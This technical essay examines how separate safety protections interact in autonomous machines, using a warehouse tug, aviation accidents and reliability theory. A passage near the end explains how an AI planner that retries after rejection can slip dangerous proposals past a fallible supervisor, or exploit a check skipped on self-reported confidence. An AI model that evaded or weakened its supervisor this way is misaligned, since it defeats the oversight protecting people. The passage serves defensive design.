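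Cohen and colleagues avoid the search for a common type of problem, in which each of several quantities has fixed lower and upper limits. If the machine has as many inputs as limited quantities and can control each quantity independently, the constraints are always compatible and the filter has an explicit formula. But the result doesn't account for input limits, which every real brake has. It also doesn't apply to the tug because the forklift that sets the tug's rear limit is moving, so that limit isn't fixed.

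These checks are still needed even when each filter has been approved separately. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives an exact feasibility test for a single quadratic barrier function with unlimited inputs, but notes that passing the test individually doesn't establish that several functions are feasible together.

When a filter finds no solution, retuning it can help if a safe command exists and the constraint merely describes the safe set badly. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which the supposed safe set contains states from which recovery is impossible. In its example, doubling a tuning constant from 4 to 8 restored a solution only temporarily, and even maximum braking from the start couldn't prevent the failure. The tug at 7.4 m can't recover either, so its engineers have to remove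 that state from the safe set rather than retune the filter.

Input limits cause similar trouble when engineers combine several requirements into a single barrier function. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) combined the requirements that an aircraft avoid other aircraft and stay within a geofence. The aircraft did both in simulation, including on a detailed flight model, but the proof sets no limits on acceleration or turning. They note that capping commands at the aircraft's real limits, or relaxing the safety constraint to respect those limits, loses the formal guarantee. Instead, they tuned the controller so that its commands stayed reasonable in the simulations.

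### Separate monitors or one integrated system

Software engineers use the term feature interaction for functions that work alone but cause problems when combined. NASA studied this with its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which uses separate monitors for dangers such as terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Skoog's presentation *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists evaluating how unintegrated monitors interact as an aim of the first phase. Flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017. One scenario combined a no-fly zone with a 600-foot obstacle, and control passed between route following, the geofence monitor and ground collision avoidance. The presentation shows that the handovers worked but doesn't report how often they failed.

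In NASA's EVAA software, a central function called the Moral Compass chooses between the monitors. According to *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, it gives control to the task with the highest consequence. Protecting people comes first, then preventing property damage, then completing the mission. An unpiloted aircraft may therefore destroy itself to avoid one with people on board. Skoog's slides classify air collisions as a loss of life and ground collisions as a loss of property. The priority order is fixed, but it ranks consequences instead of monitors. It doesn't settle a conflict between two threats to life.

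Hook and Skoog argue for separate monitors rather than a single "mother of all" monitor because they consider several simple systems more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. Separate monitors also make software easier to reuse. For example, NASA adapted the F-16's ground and air collision avoidance for EVAA. But each new monitor can conflict with any of the existing ones. Skoog's diagram of the second phase includes at least eight monitors, so there are at least 28 pairs to examine, in addition to cases where three dangers occur at once.

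The pandemic moved much of the later testing from aircraft to simulators. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that EVAA could resolve priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards, even in situations that might exceed human abilities. This is the project's own assessment, and the reliability of simulator tests depends on how well the simulator represents the aircraft, its sensors and the surrounding traffic. NASA planned to gather the missing flight evidence with a 120-pound drone, the HQ-90.

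The US Air Force combined Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground, and Auto ACAS, which prevents collisions with other aircraft, into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, or Auto ICAS (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Near the ground, a dive away from another aircraft may end in the terrain, and a pull-up away from the terrain may lead into the other aircraft. A system that tests each escape manoeuvre against both dangers can choose one that avoids both, such as a climbing turn. A system that picks the more serious danger and runs the standard manoeuvre for it may miss that option. However, a change to either part of an integrated system can affect the other, so engineers have to verify the combination again.

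The Air Force's Test Pilot School first evaluated Auto ICAS in 2015, and tests at Edwards Air Force Base followed from 2016, according to Aviation Week's *ACAS for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017). Norris, in *Inside View*, calls it the first combined air and ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft. Aviation Week's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16* reports that the flight tests proved the system viable, but quotes Lockheed Martin's programme manager as saying there was "no official requirement" for it. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, cites a projection that Auto ICAS would save eight pilots, 18 aircraft and $2.2 billion by 2040 on two types of fighter. AFRL also says that one technical gap remained and that the system needed more development and flight tests.

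NASA and the Air Force tested different aircraft in different situations, so their results can't show which design is safer. Among more recent systems, the combined barrier function of Molnar and colleagues and the Guardrails system on the X-62 follow the integrated approach. Guardrails checks the altitude limits and the geofence with the same simulated turn, so the two protections can't trigger different manoeuvres.

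As a compromise, one monitor could rule out another's manoeuvre without taking control itself. Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second phase suggests this is possible, since it includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres ordered by consequence. Similarly, each of the tug's protections could output the range of braking it permits, and arbitration would choose a value in the overlap. With the pallet 7.4 m ahead and the forklift 2 m behind, the front protection permits 1.33 m/s² or more and the rear protection 1.33 m/s² or less, so only that value satisfies both. Arbitration would need the ranking by consequence only when the ranges don't overlap. This approach keeps the protections separate and is easy to test because the tug's braking is a single number, but it becomes harder when the tug may also steer.

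### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, most of them, Swissinfo reports, Russian schoolchildren. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, the systems coordinate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend.

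The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then issued them a climb instruction. They followed the controller and descended, as did the Boeing's crew, who were following TCAS.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
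| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | the Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | the aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, names two immediate causes of the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision. The controller didn't notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS order. The systemic causes it lists include the poor integration of TCAS into aviation. The rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The air navigation company had also tolerated for years having only one controller work during quiet periods at night.

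TCAS and the controller were two protections with no effective arbitration between them. TCAS coordinated its orders to the two aircraft, but not with the controller's order. The controller relied on the radio to learn about the TCAS orders, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between the TCAS order and the controller's, under rules that FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes as ambiguous enough for regulators and manufacturers to interpret differently.

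TCAS now has fixed priority over the controller, so pilots follow it even when the two conflict. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that crews trained in the United States already did this and that ICAO now agrees. ICAO also instructs controllers not to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot has reported a TCAS order. This priority makes sense because TCAS coordinates both aircraft and acts when the controller has already failed to keep them apart.

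Version 7.1 of the TCAS II software is also better at detecting when one aircraft isn't following its order, and it can then reverse both orders. In a situation like Überlingen, it could order the crew obeying TCAS to climb while the other aircraft continues to descend. Reversals matter because a priority rule protects people only if everyone follows it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions.

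The same conflict can occur in a warehouse if a central traffic system orders the tug to clear a crossing while the tug's supervisor is braking for a person. The supervisor should take priority and immediately report the braking to the traffic system, so that the traffic system doesn't send another vehicle into the space the tug was supposed to clear.

### Sharing control with a person

The Überlingen collision supports giving an automatic protection priority over human instructions, but this priority can also be fatal. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software repeatedly intervened against the pilots' wishes because of faulty sensor data. They attribute the escalation partly to a fixed assignment of authority.

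Their alternative applies when a person and an automatic assistant control a machine together and the machine executes the sum of their commands. A safety filter adjusts only the assistant's command *y*<sub>a</sub>. Each of the filter's constraints comes from an arbitration control barrier function *b*, which must satisfy

d*b*/d*t* + *α*(*b*) ≥ 0 when *y*<sub>a</sub> = 0,

for every state in its safe set. Switching the assistant off therefore always satisfies every constraint, and the filter can never be left without a solution, however many constraints the designers add. The tug's front and rear protections have no such common action.

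The constraints in Uzun and Yildiz's simulation keep the pilot's workload between two bounds, because too little work can make a pilot lose track of the situation. Workload here is the square of the pilot's control command plus the square of its rate of change. In the version published in 2025, the bounds depended on the actual state of the aircraft. A faulty assistant changed that state and so shifted the bounds meant to restrain it. When the error grew slowly, the filter kept adapting and letting the faulty command through.

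The new version also simulates how the aircraft would fly with the pilot alone. It derives the workload bounds from that simulation, which the assistant can't influence, and limits how far the real aircraft may depart from the simulated flight. Uzun and Yildiz tested this on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with the pilot alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

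| Assistant | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| slowly drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| stuck at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| commands reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| commands 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter greatly reduced the harm from every fault, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of a healthy assistant and altered that assistant's commands 58% of the time. The experiment used a short formula with known parameters in place of a human pilot, and the baseline simulation used the same formula. Real pilots get tired, change their strategy and differ from one another, so the baseline would be less accurate for them, by an amount the experiment doesn't measure.

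The method also assumes that it is safe to fall back on the person's control. For the unconscious F-16 pilot whom Auto GCAS saved, switching the automation off would have been fatal. A filter of this kind can limit how much the planner helps a remote operator steer the tug around a pallet. The supervisor still has to check the combined command and be able to brake, because if the video link fails, the operator's last steering command is no safer than the planner's.

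## Counting the risk that remains

Even after a team has settled how its protections interact, some dangerous commands will still reach the wheels. The team has to estimate how often this will happen to judge whether the tug is safe enough. The obvious method, multiplying the failure rates of the separate parts, can underestimate the frequency by a factor of ten or more.

### Multiplying the rates

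Suppose the tug's planner proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, and the supervisor misses one in 100 of these actions. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per hour, or once every 10,000 hours.

Now suppose that one dangerous proposal in ten results from a fault in the laser scanner. The planner drives towards a pallet because the scan doesn't show it, and the supervisor approves the command for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. The supervisor misses all of these cases and 1% of the others, so the rate is

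0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109 per hour,

or about once in 920 hours. Ten tugs that each drive 2,000 hours a year would let through about 22 dangerous actions a year instead of two.

The correct calculation uses the supervisor's 10.9% miss rate in situations where the planner fails. A team that tests the supervisor by sending it dangerous commands on a tug with a working scanner will measure a miss rate of 1%, which is accurate for those tests but doesn't apply to the situations where the planner fails.

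The shared fault also determines which improvements are worthwhile. If the team improves the supervisor so that it misses only a tenth as many of the other cases, the interval grows only from 920 to 990 hours. If a second, different sensor reduces the shared cases from one in ten to one in a hundred, the interval grows to about 5,000 hours. For a real machine, the team should therefore list the causes of dangerous proposals, estimate how often each occurs and what fraction of the resulting proposals the supervisor would miss, multiply the two numbers for each cause, and add up the products.

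### Evidence against independence

People often assume that failures are independent because separate teams seem unlikely to make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. Working separately from one specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

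Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Some parts of the problem were evidently hard for many programmers. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°. Similar education doesn't explain the shared failures, since programs from different universities also failed together. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

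Using two versions still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average pair failed together on 13. A system that fails only when both versions fail would therefore fail about 54 times less often than one version. If the versions failed independently, however, a pair would fail together less than once per million inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, add that Airbus flight controls have accumulated massive operating experience with apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse.

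Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one problem and short programs, and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless. Some advocates of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require, experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent. Joint failures would be so rare that observing enough of them would take about as long as testing the whole system.

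The question has become topical again because language models can now produce many versions of a program with little effort, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model may well contain the same mistakes, because the model's training influences all of them. The same applies to two of the tug's neural networks if engineers train both on the same recordings.

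### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe an arrangement in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

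They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex channel fails when the system needs it, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. If we cautiously assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does, the system fails exactly when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. These two events are independent because whether the simple channel is perfect is fixed and does not depend on how difficult the situation is. With two ordinary channels, a failure of one suggests that the situation is difficult, which makes a failure of the other more likely.

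Nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail might wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for faults that the channels have in common:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's estimates when there is no such common fault. With *C* = 10<sup>−5</sup>, *P*<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup> and *P*<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−2</sup>, the bound is about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. If the team improves both channels to 10<sup>−4</sup>, the bound only falls to just over 10<sup>−5</sup>, because *C* doesn't change. British nuclear guidance recommends 10<sup>−5</sup> as the limit for claims about common-cause faults.

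For a supervisor that continuously monitors another component, the corresponding bound is a rate:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ *M* + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>.

*M* is the rate of failures caused by shared mechanisms such as sensors, and *F*<sub>A</sub> is the monitored component's rate of other dangerous failures. On the tug, *M* is 0.001 and *F*<sub>A</sub> is 0.009 per hour. If the supervisor has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the bound is 0.00109, the same number as before.

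But the 1% is now *P*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the supervisor misses anything apart from the scanner faults. If the team knows that the supervisor misses one dangerous action in 100, it is certainly imperfect, so *P*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the formula does not lower the estimated risk at all. Since all ten tugs run the same software, they would all have the same flaw. The company should expect 20 missed actions a year if there is no flaw and as many as 200 if there is. The figure of 22 is an average of these two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

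Evidence for a particular value of *P*<sub>B</sub> is hard to find. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> credible for well-verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them. A single failure in testing disproves the claim that the channel is perfect. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failures are so rare that they make no practical difference.

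Using one number *C* for all connected doubts is also a simplification. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer an alternative that doesn't assume independent beliefs. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup> and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup> can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10<sup>−8</sup>. The remaining 15% is doubt, and if that doubt is justified, the true probability could be much higher.

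Even a perfect monitor can check the wrong property. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled rapidly. Exactly as its designers had specified, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection, and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

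### Voting and false alarms

A team can use several monitors and decide how many must object before the tug stops. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions. At the tug's 36,000 decisions an hour, one monitor causes 3.6 needless stops an hour. With one dangerous proposal every 100 hours and independent errors, the rules compare as follows:

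| The tug stops if | Dangerous actions missed | Needless stops | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only monitor objects | 1% | 3.6 an hour | 1 in 365 |
| either of two objects | 0.01% | 7.2 an hour | 1 in 720 |
| both of two object | 2% | one in 2,800 hours | 96% |
| two of three object | 0.03% | one in 930 hours | 90% |

Even if a monitor raises a false alarm in only 1 of every 10,000 safe cases, nearly all of its alarms are false, because real danger is much rarer than that. Workers may well respond by switching the monitor off.

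Needless stops can also cause accidents. Suppose a forklift hits the tug from behind in one of every 10,000 needless stops. If the team adds a second monitor and lets either one stop the tug, the second monitor catches about one dangerous action every 10,000 hours that the first would have missed, but its needless stops cause an additional forklift collision every 2,800 hours. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add up both kinds of failure, weighting each by how much harm it does.

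The two-of-three rule looks best when the monitors' errors are independent, and shared causes of error reduce its advantage. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses and a tenth of its false alarms have causes that affect all three at once, such as light scattering from shiny film. The rule then misses 0.12% of dangerous actions, four times as many as with independent errors. Needless stops increase far more, from one every 930 hours to more than one every three hours, and only about 3% of stops are justified. The rule still misses fewer dangerous actions and causes fewer needless stops than a single monitor.

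The logic that combines the monitors can also be a common cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier couldn't transmit its commands. A separate monitor detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its readings unless both fuel computers had failed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would reveal the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

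### MCAS and one faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, the difference was 59°. MCAS pushed the nose down in response to these false readings, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

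According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS.

A real sensor failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and caused warnings about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The fault that activated MCAS therefore also distracted the pilots, whom Boeing was relying on to protect against it. Boeing had in effect measured how often pilots would miss the fault when these distractions were absent. Shepardson (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed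 they would".

Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric stabiliser control. A different crew did this when the same aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the Lion Air crash, and they landed safely. The crews on the two later flights lost control. These three flights cast doubt on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

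Whenever the pilots corrected the stabiliser and released the switch, MCAS could also move it again five seconds later, so a limit on each command didn't limit the total effect of repeated commands. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

The changes the FAA (2020) approved address both problems. MCAS now uses both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch. The flight control computers also cross-check stabiliser commands and stop erroneous ones, so safety after such a fault no longer depends on how quickly the pilots react.

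Using both sensors has much the same effect as requiring alarms from two monitors. It prevents most false activations, but a failed sensor may also stop MCAS from acting when it should. Comparing the sensors can't reveal an error that affects both equally. An earlier repair had left Lion Air's faulty sensor miscalibrated, and the same workshop could make the same mistake on both sensors. The FAA reports that the revised repair instructions include an independent final check and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before flying it again.

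### When the AI component can try again

Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured supervisor guarantees safety regardless of the primary controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when this holds if the supervisor's check can make mistakes. The paper is an unreviewed draft with proofs but no experiments.

Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous proposals. Many AI planners produce several candidates or try again after a rejection. If every candidate is dangerous and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through after *k* tries is

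1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. If the check always makes the same mistake on all candidates, trying again makes no difference. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and a dangerous proposal is certain to get through within 20 tries.

The remedy is for the supervisor to calculate a whole set of safe actions, instead of testing each proposal, and let the AI component choose any of them. If the set has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous action, the AI component can't raise the risk in that decision above 5%, however many candidates it tries. Wan and colleagues prove that such a limit on the whole set is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every possible AI component. The tug's supervisor can certify a set of speeds by calculating the highest safe speed from the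 shortest distance that the position error allows. Every speed up to that limit is then safe, provided the error stays within 0.2 m.

The guarantee also requires that the AI component can't bypass the supervisor or weaken its check. The machine must execute either an action from the certified set or the fallback. The AI component's suggestions can safely shrink that set but must never enlarge it. For example, if a rule skipped the check whenever the AI component reported high confidence, a faulty component could report high confidence and its unsafe commands could be executed.

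For a whole run, Wan and colleagues give the bound

P(any violation) ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*<sub>*t*</sub> + *η*.

Γ is the probability that the machine's true state ever lies outside the supervisor's range of possible states. *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that, in decision *t*, the calculation accepts an action that is unsafe for some state in that range. *η* is the probability that the safety proof made during design doesn't hold, for example because the brakes are weaker than assumed.

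An eight-hour shift has 288,000 decisions, so even an *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> of one in a million adds up to 0.29. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation without random sampling. If engineers have verified the calculation, every *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is zero. With Γ and *η* each at 10<sup>−4</sup> per shift, the tug would then break a limit in at most one shift in 5,000.

Γ has to cover every state variable over the whole shift. Separate 95% ranges for the tug's position, heading and speed are not enough, because all three have to hold at once. The range must also remain valid for any planner. If engineers calibrate it on one planner's trips, it may fail after an update, because the new planner can take the tug into different situations.

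A second theorem limits what any supervisor can achieve when its sensors can't fully distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Let *α* be the largest acceptable probability of certifying a dangerous action, *β* the probability of refusing an action that is in fact safe, and *δ* a measure of how different the sensor data are in the two situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (impossible to confuse). Then

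*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

The tug's scanner can't see the forks of the parked pallet truck, so *δ* is 0. A supervisor that lets the tug drive into the forks at most 1% of the time must therefore refuse to let it through an empty aisle at least 99% of the time. A low-mounted sensor that raises *δ* to 0.95 could reduce these needless refusals to 4%. Without that sensor, the warehouse can ban parked pallet trucks from the aisle, or the tug can stop or take a route that is safe whether or not the forks are there.

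The theorems cover machines in which every command passes through one supervisor, as on the tug. If separate supervisors controlled the steering and the brakes, engineers would have to work out the bound again, because what one supervisor can infer about the machine's state may depend on what the other does.

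## Testing the combination

A risk estimate leaves out every failure that the team hasn't thought of. Tests of the assembled machine can reveal some of these, but if two protections conflict, the machine may crash during the test. Teams therefore begin with a hazard analysis on paper, then check the decision logic with software, inject faults in simulation, and move to real hardware last. At each stage they have to test the whole system. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that critics fault many earlier approaches for stress-testing individual components instead.

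### Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding dangerous commands, including those that occur while every part works as designed. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and a safety constraint for each hazard.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which parts and people send commands to which others and what feedback they receive.
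3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to hold it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could arise, and write a requirement that prevents it.

For the tug's brake command, the third step might produce this list:

| The brake command is | Example |
|---|---|
| given when it is unsafe | the tug brakes fully with a forklift 1 m behind |
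| missing | the scanner doesn't detect the forks of a pallet truck |
| late | the brake responds 0.15 s later than the supervisor team assumed |
| too short | the planner regains control because one scan missed the pallet |

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. An envelope monitor checks quantities such as angle of attack, roll and load, and hands control to the onboard pilot when one of them exceeds its limit. The pilot can also take over at any time.

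The analysis covers five kinds of loss and six hazards. The table shows some of the unsafe control actions it identified.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| the filter's command comes too late | the calculation overruns its time slot | finish within part of the slot |
| the filter commands the wrong speed | it sends feet per second and the receiver expects knots | use the receiver's units and format |
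| the filter can't find a safe command | someone switched it off and on again when the aircraft was already too close | check for violations and warn the crew first |
| the monitor takes control needlessly | sensor noise near a limit | keep the network and filter within the limits despite noise |
| the pilot takes over too late | distraction, or losing sight of the lead aircraft | end the test |

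The units error alone would make the aircraft fly 69% faster than the filter intended.

The filter's commands must stay within the envelope monitor's limits. Otherwise an escape manoeuvre could trip the monitor, which would disconnect the filter while it was avoiding a collision. The filter must also work in every state that the monitor allows, or the aircraft could enter one where the filter's commands are unsafe and the monitor doesn't intervene. Testing either protection alone wouldn't reveal a mismatch. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues leave open how large the buffer between the two sets of limits should be.

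The tug could have the same fault. Suppose its motor controller treats any deceleration above 1.8 m/s² as wheel slip and reduces braking to 1 m/s². Every emergency stop would then trigger this protection, and a tug that started to react 5.4 m from a pallet would hit it at about 2.8 m/s.

The analysis also improved the Have Leash design by showing that it needed six more signals, including status reports to the pilot, and a check that the aircraft starts each test far enough from the geofence and the lead aircraft. But STPA finds only what the analysts think to ask about, and it doesn't estimate how often anything will happen. The requirements were also at an early stage, and the study includes no flights that could have shown what the team overlooked.

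### Formal checking of the decision logic

The supervisor needs checking too. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their tutorial on run-time assurance that a second supervisor added to check the first would need a third to check it. Supporters of the Simplex architecture prefer instead to keep the switching logic simple enough to verify.

Suppose the tug's logic has five modes and receives six yes-or-no signals. That makes 320 combinations in a single cycle, which a patient tester could work through. But the signals can follow one another in about 10<sup>36</sup> different ways over just two seconds. A model checker can still cover them all, because many sequences lead to the same state and it needs to examine each state only once. For the tug, it could prove that

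- the planner's command never reaches the wheels while the front protection requests braking,
- the planner can't drive after a stop that requires approval until a person has given it, and
- the planner regains control only after two continuous seconds of clear readings.

The rule that the planner regains control only after two seconds of clear readings is easy to get wrong. Suppose an alarm ends and a two-second timer starts. A new alarm sounds at 1.5 s and ends at 1.8 s, but the code doesn't reset the timer. The planner then regains control at 2 s, after only 0.2 s of clear readings. A test with only one alarm would miss this fault, but a model checker would find it and print the sequence of events that causes it.

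The proof covers only how the logic responds to its inputs, which may be wrong. Benjumea and colleagues checked a model of the inspection robot's safety program in which beliefs such as "too close" stand in for the raw laser data. If the laser misses an obstacle, the program never forms that belief and the proved response never begins. The tug's logic would likewise pass every check even though its scanner can't detect a pallet truck's forks.

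Formal methods also scale poorly to large systems. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) judge them impractical for validating a complete drone system and use simulation instead.

### Injecting faults where mechanisms meet

A drone's mission software, autopilot and remote pilot can all change how it flies. The mission software may respond to a lost signal after 20 seconds and the autopilot after 60. Chambers and colleagues built SaFUZZ to search for failures in such combinations. Experts specify which modes, actions, delays and disturbances to combine. The tool flies a simulated mission until the chosen combination of modes occurs, waits for a randomly selected time, and injects an action such as a pilot taking over. A decision tree then classifies the run as a success, a failure or an invalid test. Runs where the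 intended combination never occurred count as invalid.

In one experiment, a person switched the drone to a manual mode during take-off, with 20 runs for each range of delays:

| Delay before the takeover | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 s | 100% |
| 1 to 5 s | 65% |
| 5 to 10 s | 0% |

The delay mattered because the autopilot changed modes during take-off. In the middle range, every failure occurred before the autopilot had switched from its initial stabilising mode to accepting commands from the mission software. A tester who tried only late takeovers would have seen 20 successes. SaFUZZ found several failures that the drone's developers had missed, and the team checked its results on real drones.

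Timing also changed the outcome in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), which used language models to generate fault tests for a simulated car. The car tolerated a delayed sensor signal during the first 120 seconds, but the same fault between 175 and 375 seconds caused unacceptable changes in engine speed. In another test, combining a delay in one sensor with a stuck value in another changed the car's behaviour from safe to faulty.

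For the tug, the team could start with these tests:

| Test | What the team injects | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| frozen sensor | from 10 m before a pallet, the scanner repeats its last scan with new time stamps | the supervisor detects the fault within 1.15 s |
| late messages | every brake command arrives 0.15 s late | the brake closes because the commands are too old |
| two alarms at once | a pallet 7.4 m ahead and a forklift 2 m behind | the tug brakes at 1.33 m/s² |
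| fault during handover | the scanner fails in the cycle in which the planner regains control | the fallback brakes |
| repeated switching | a false obstacle appears in one scan every 2.5 s | the tug stops and waits for a person |

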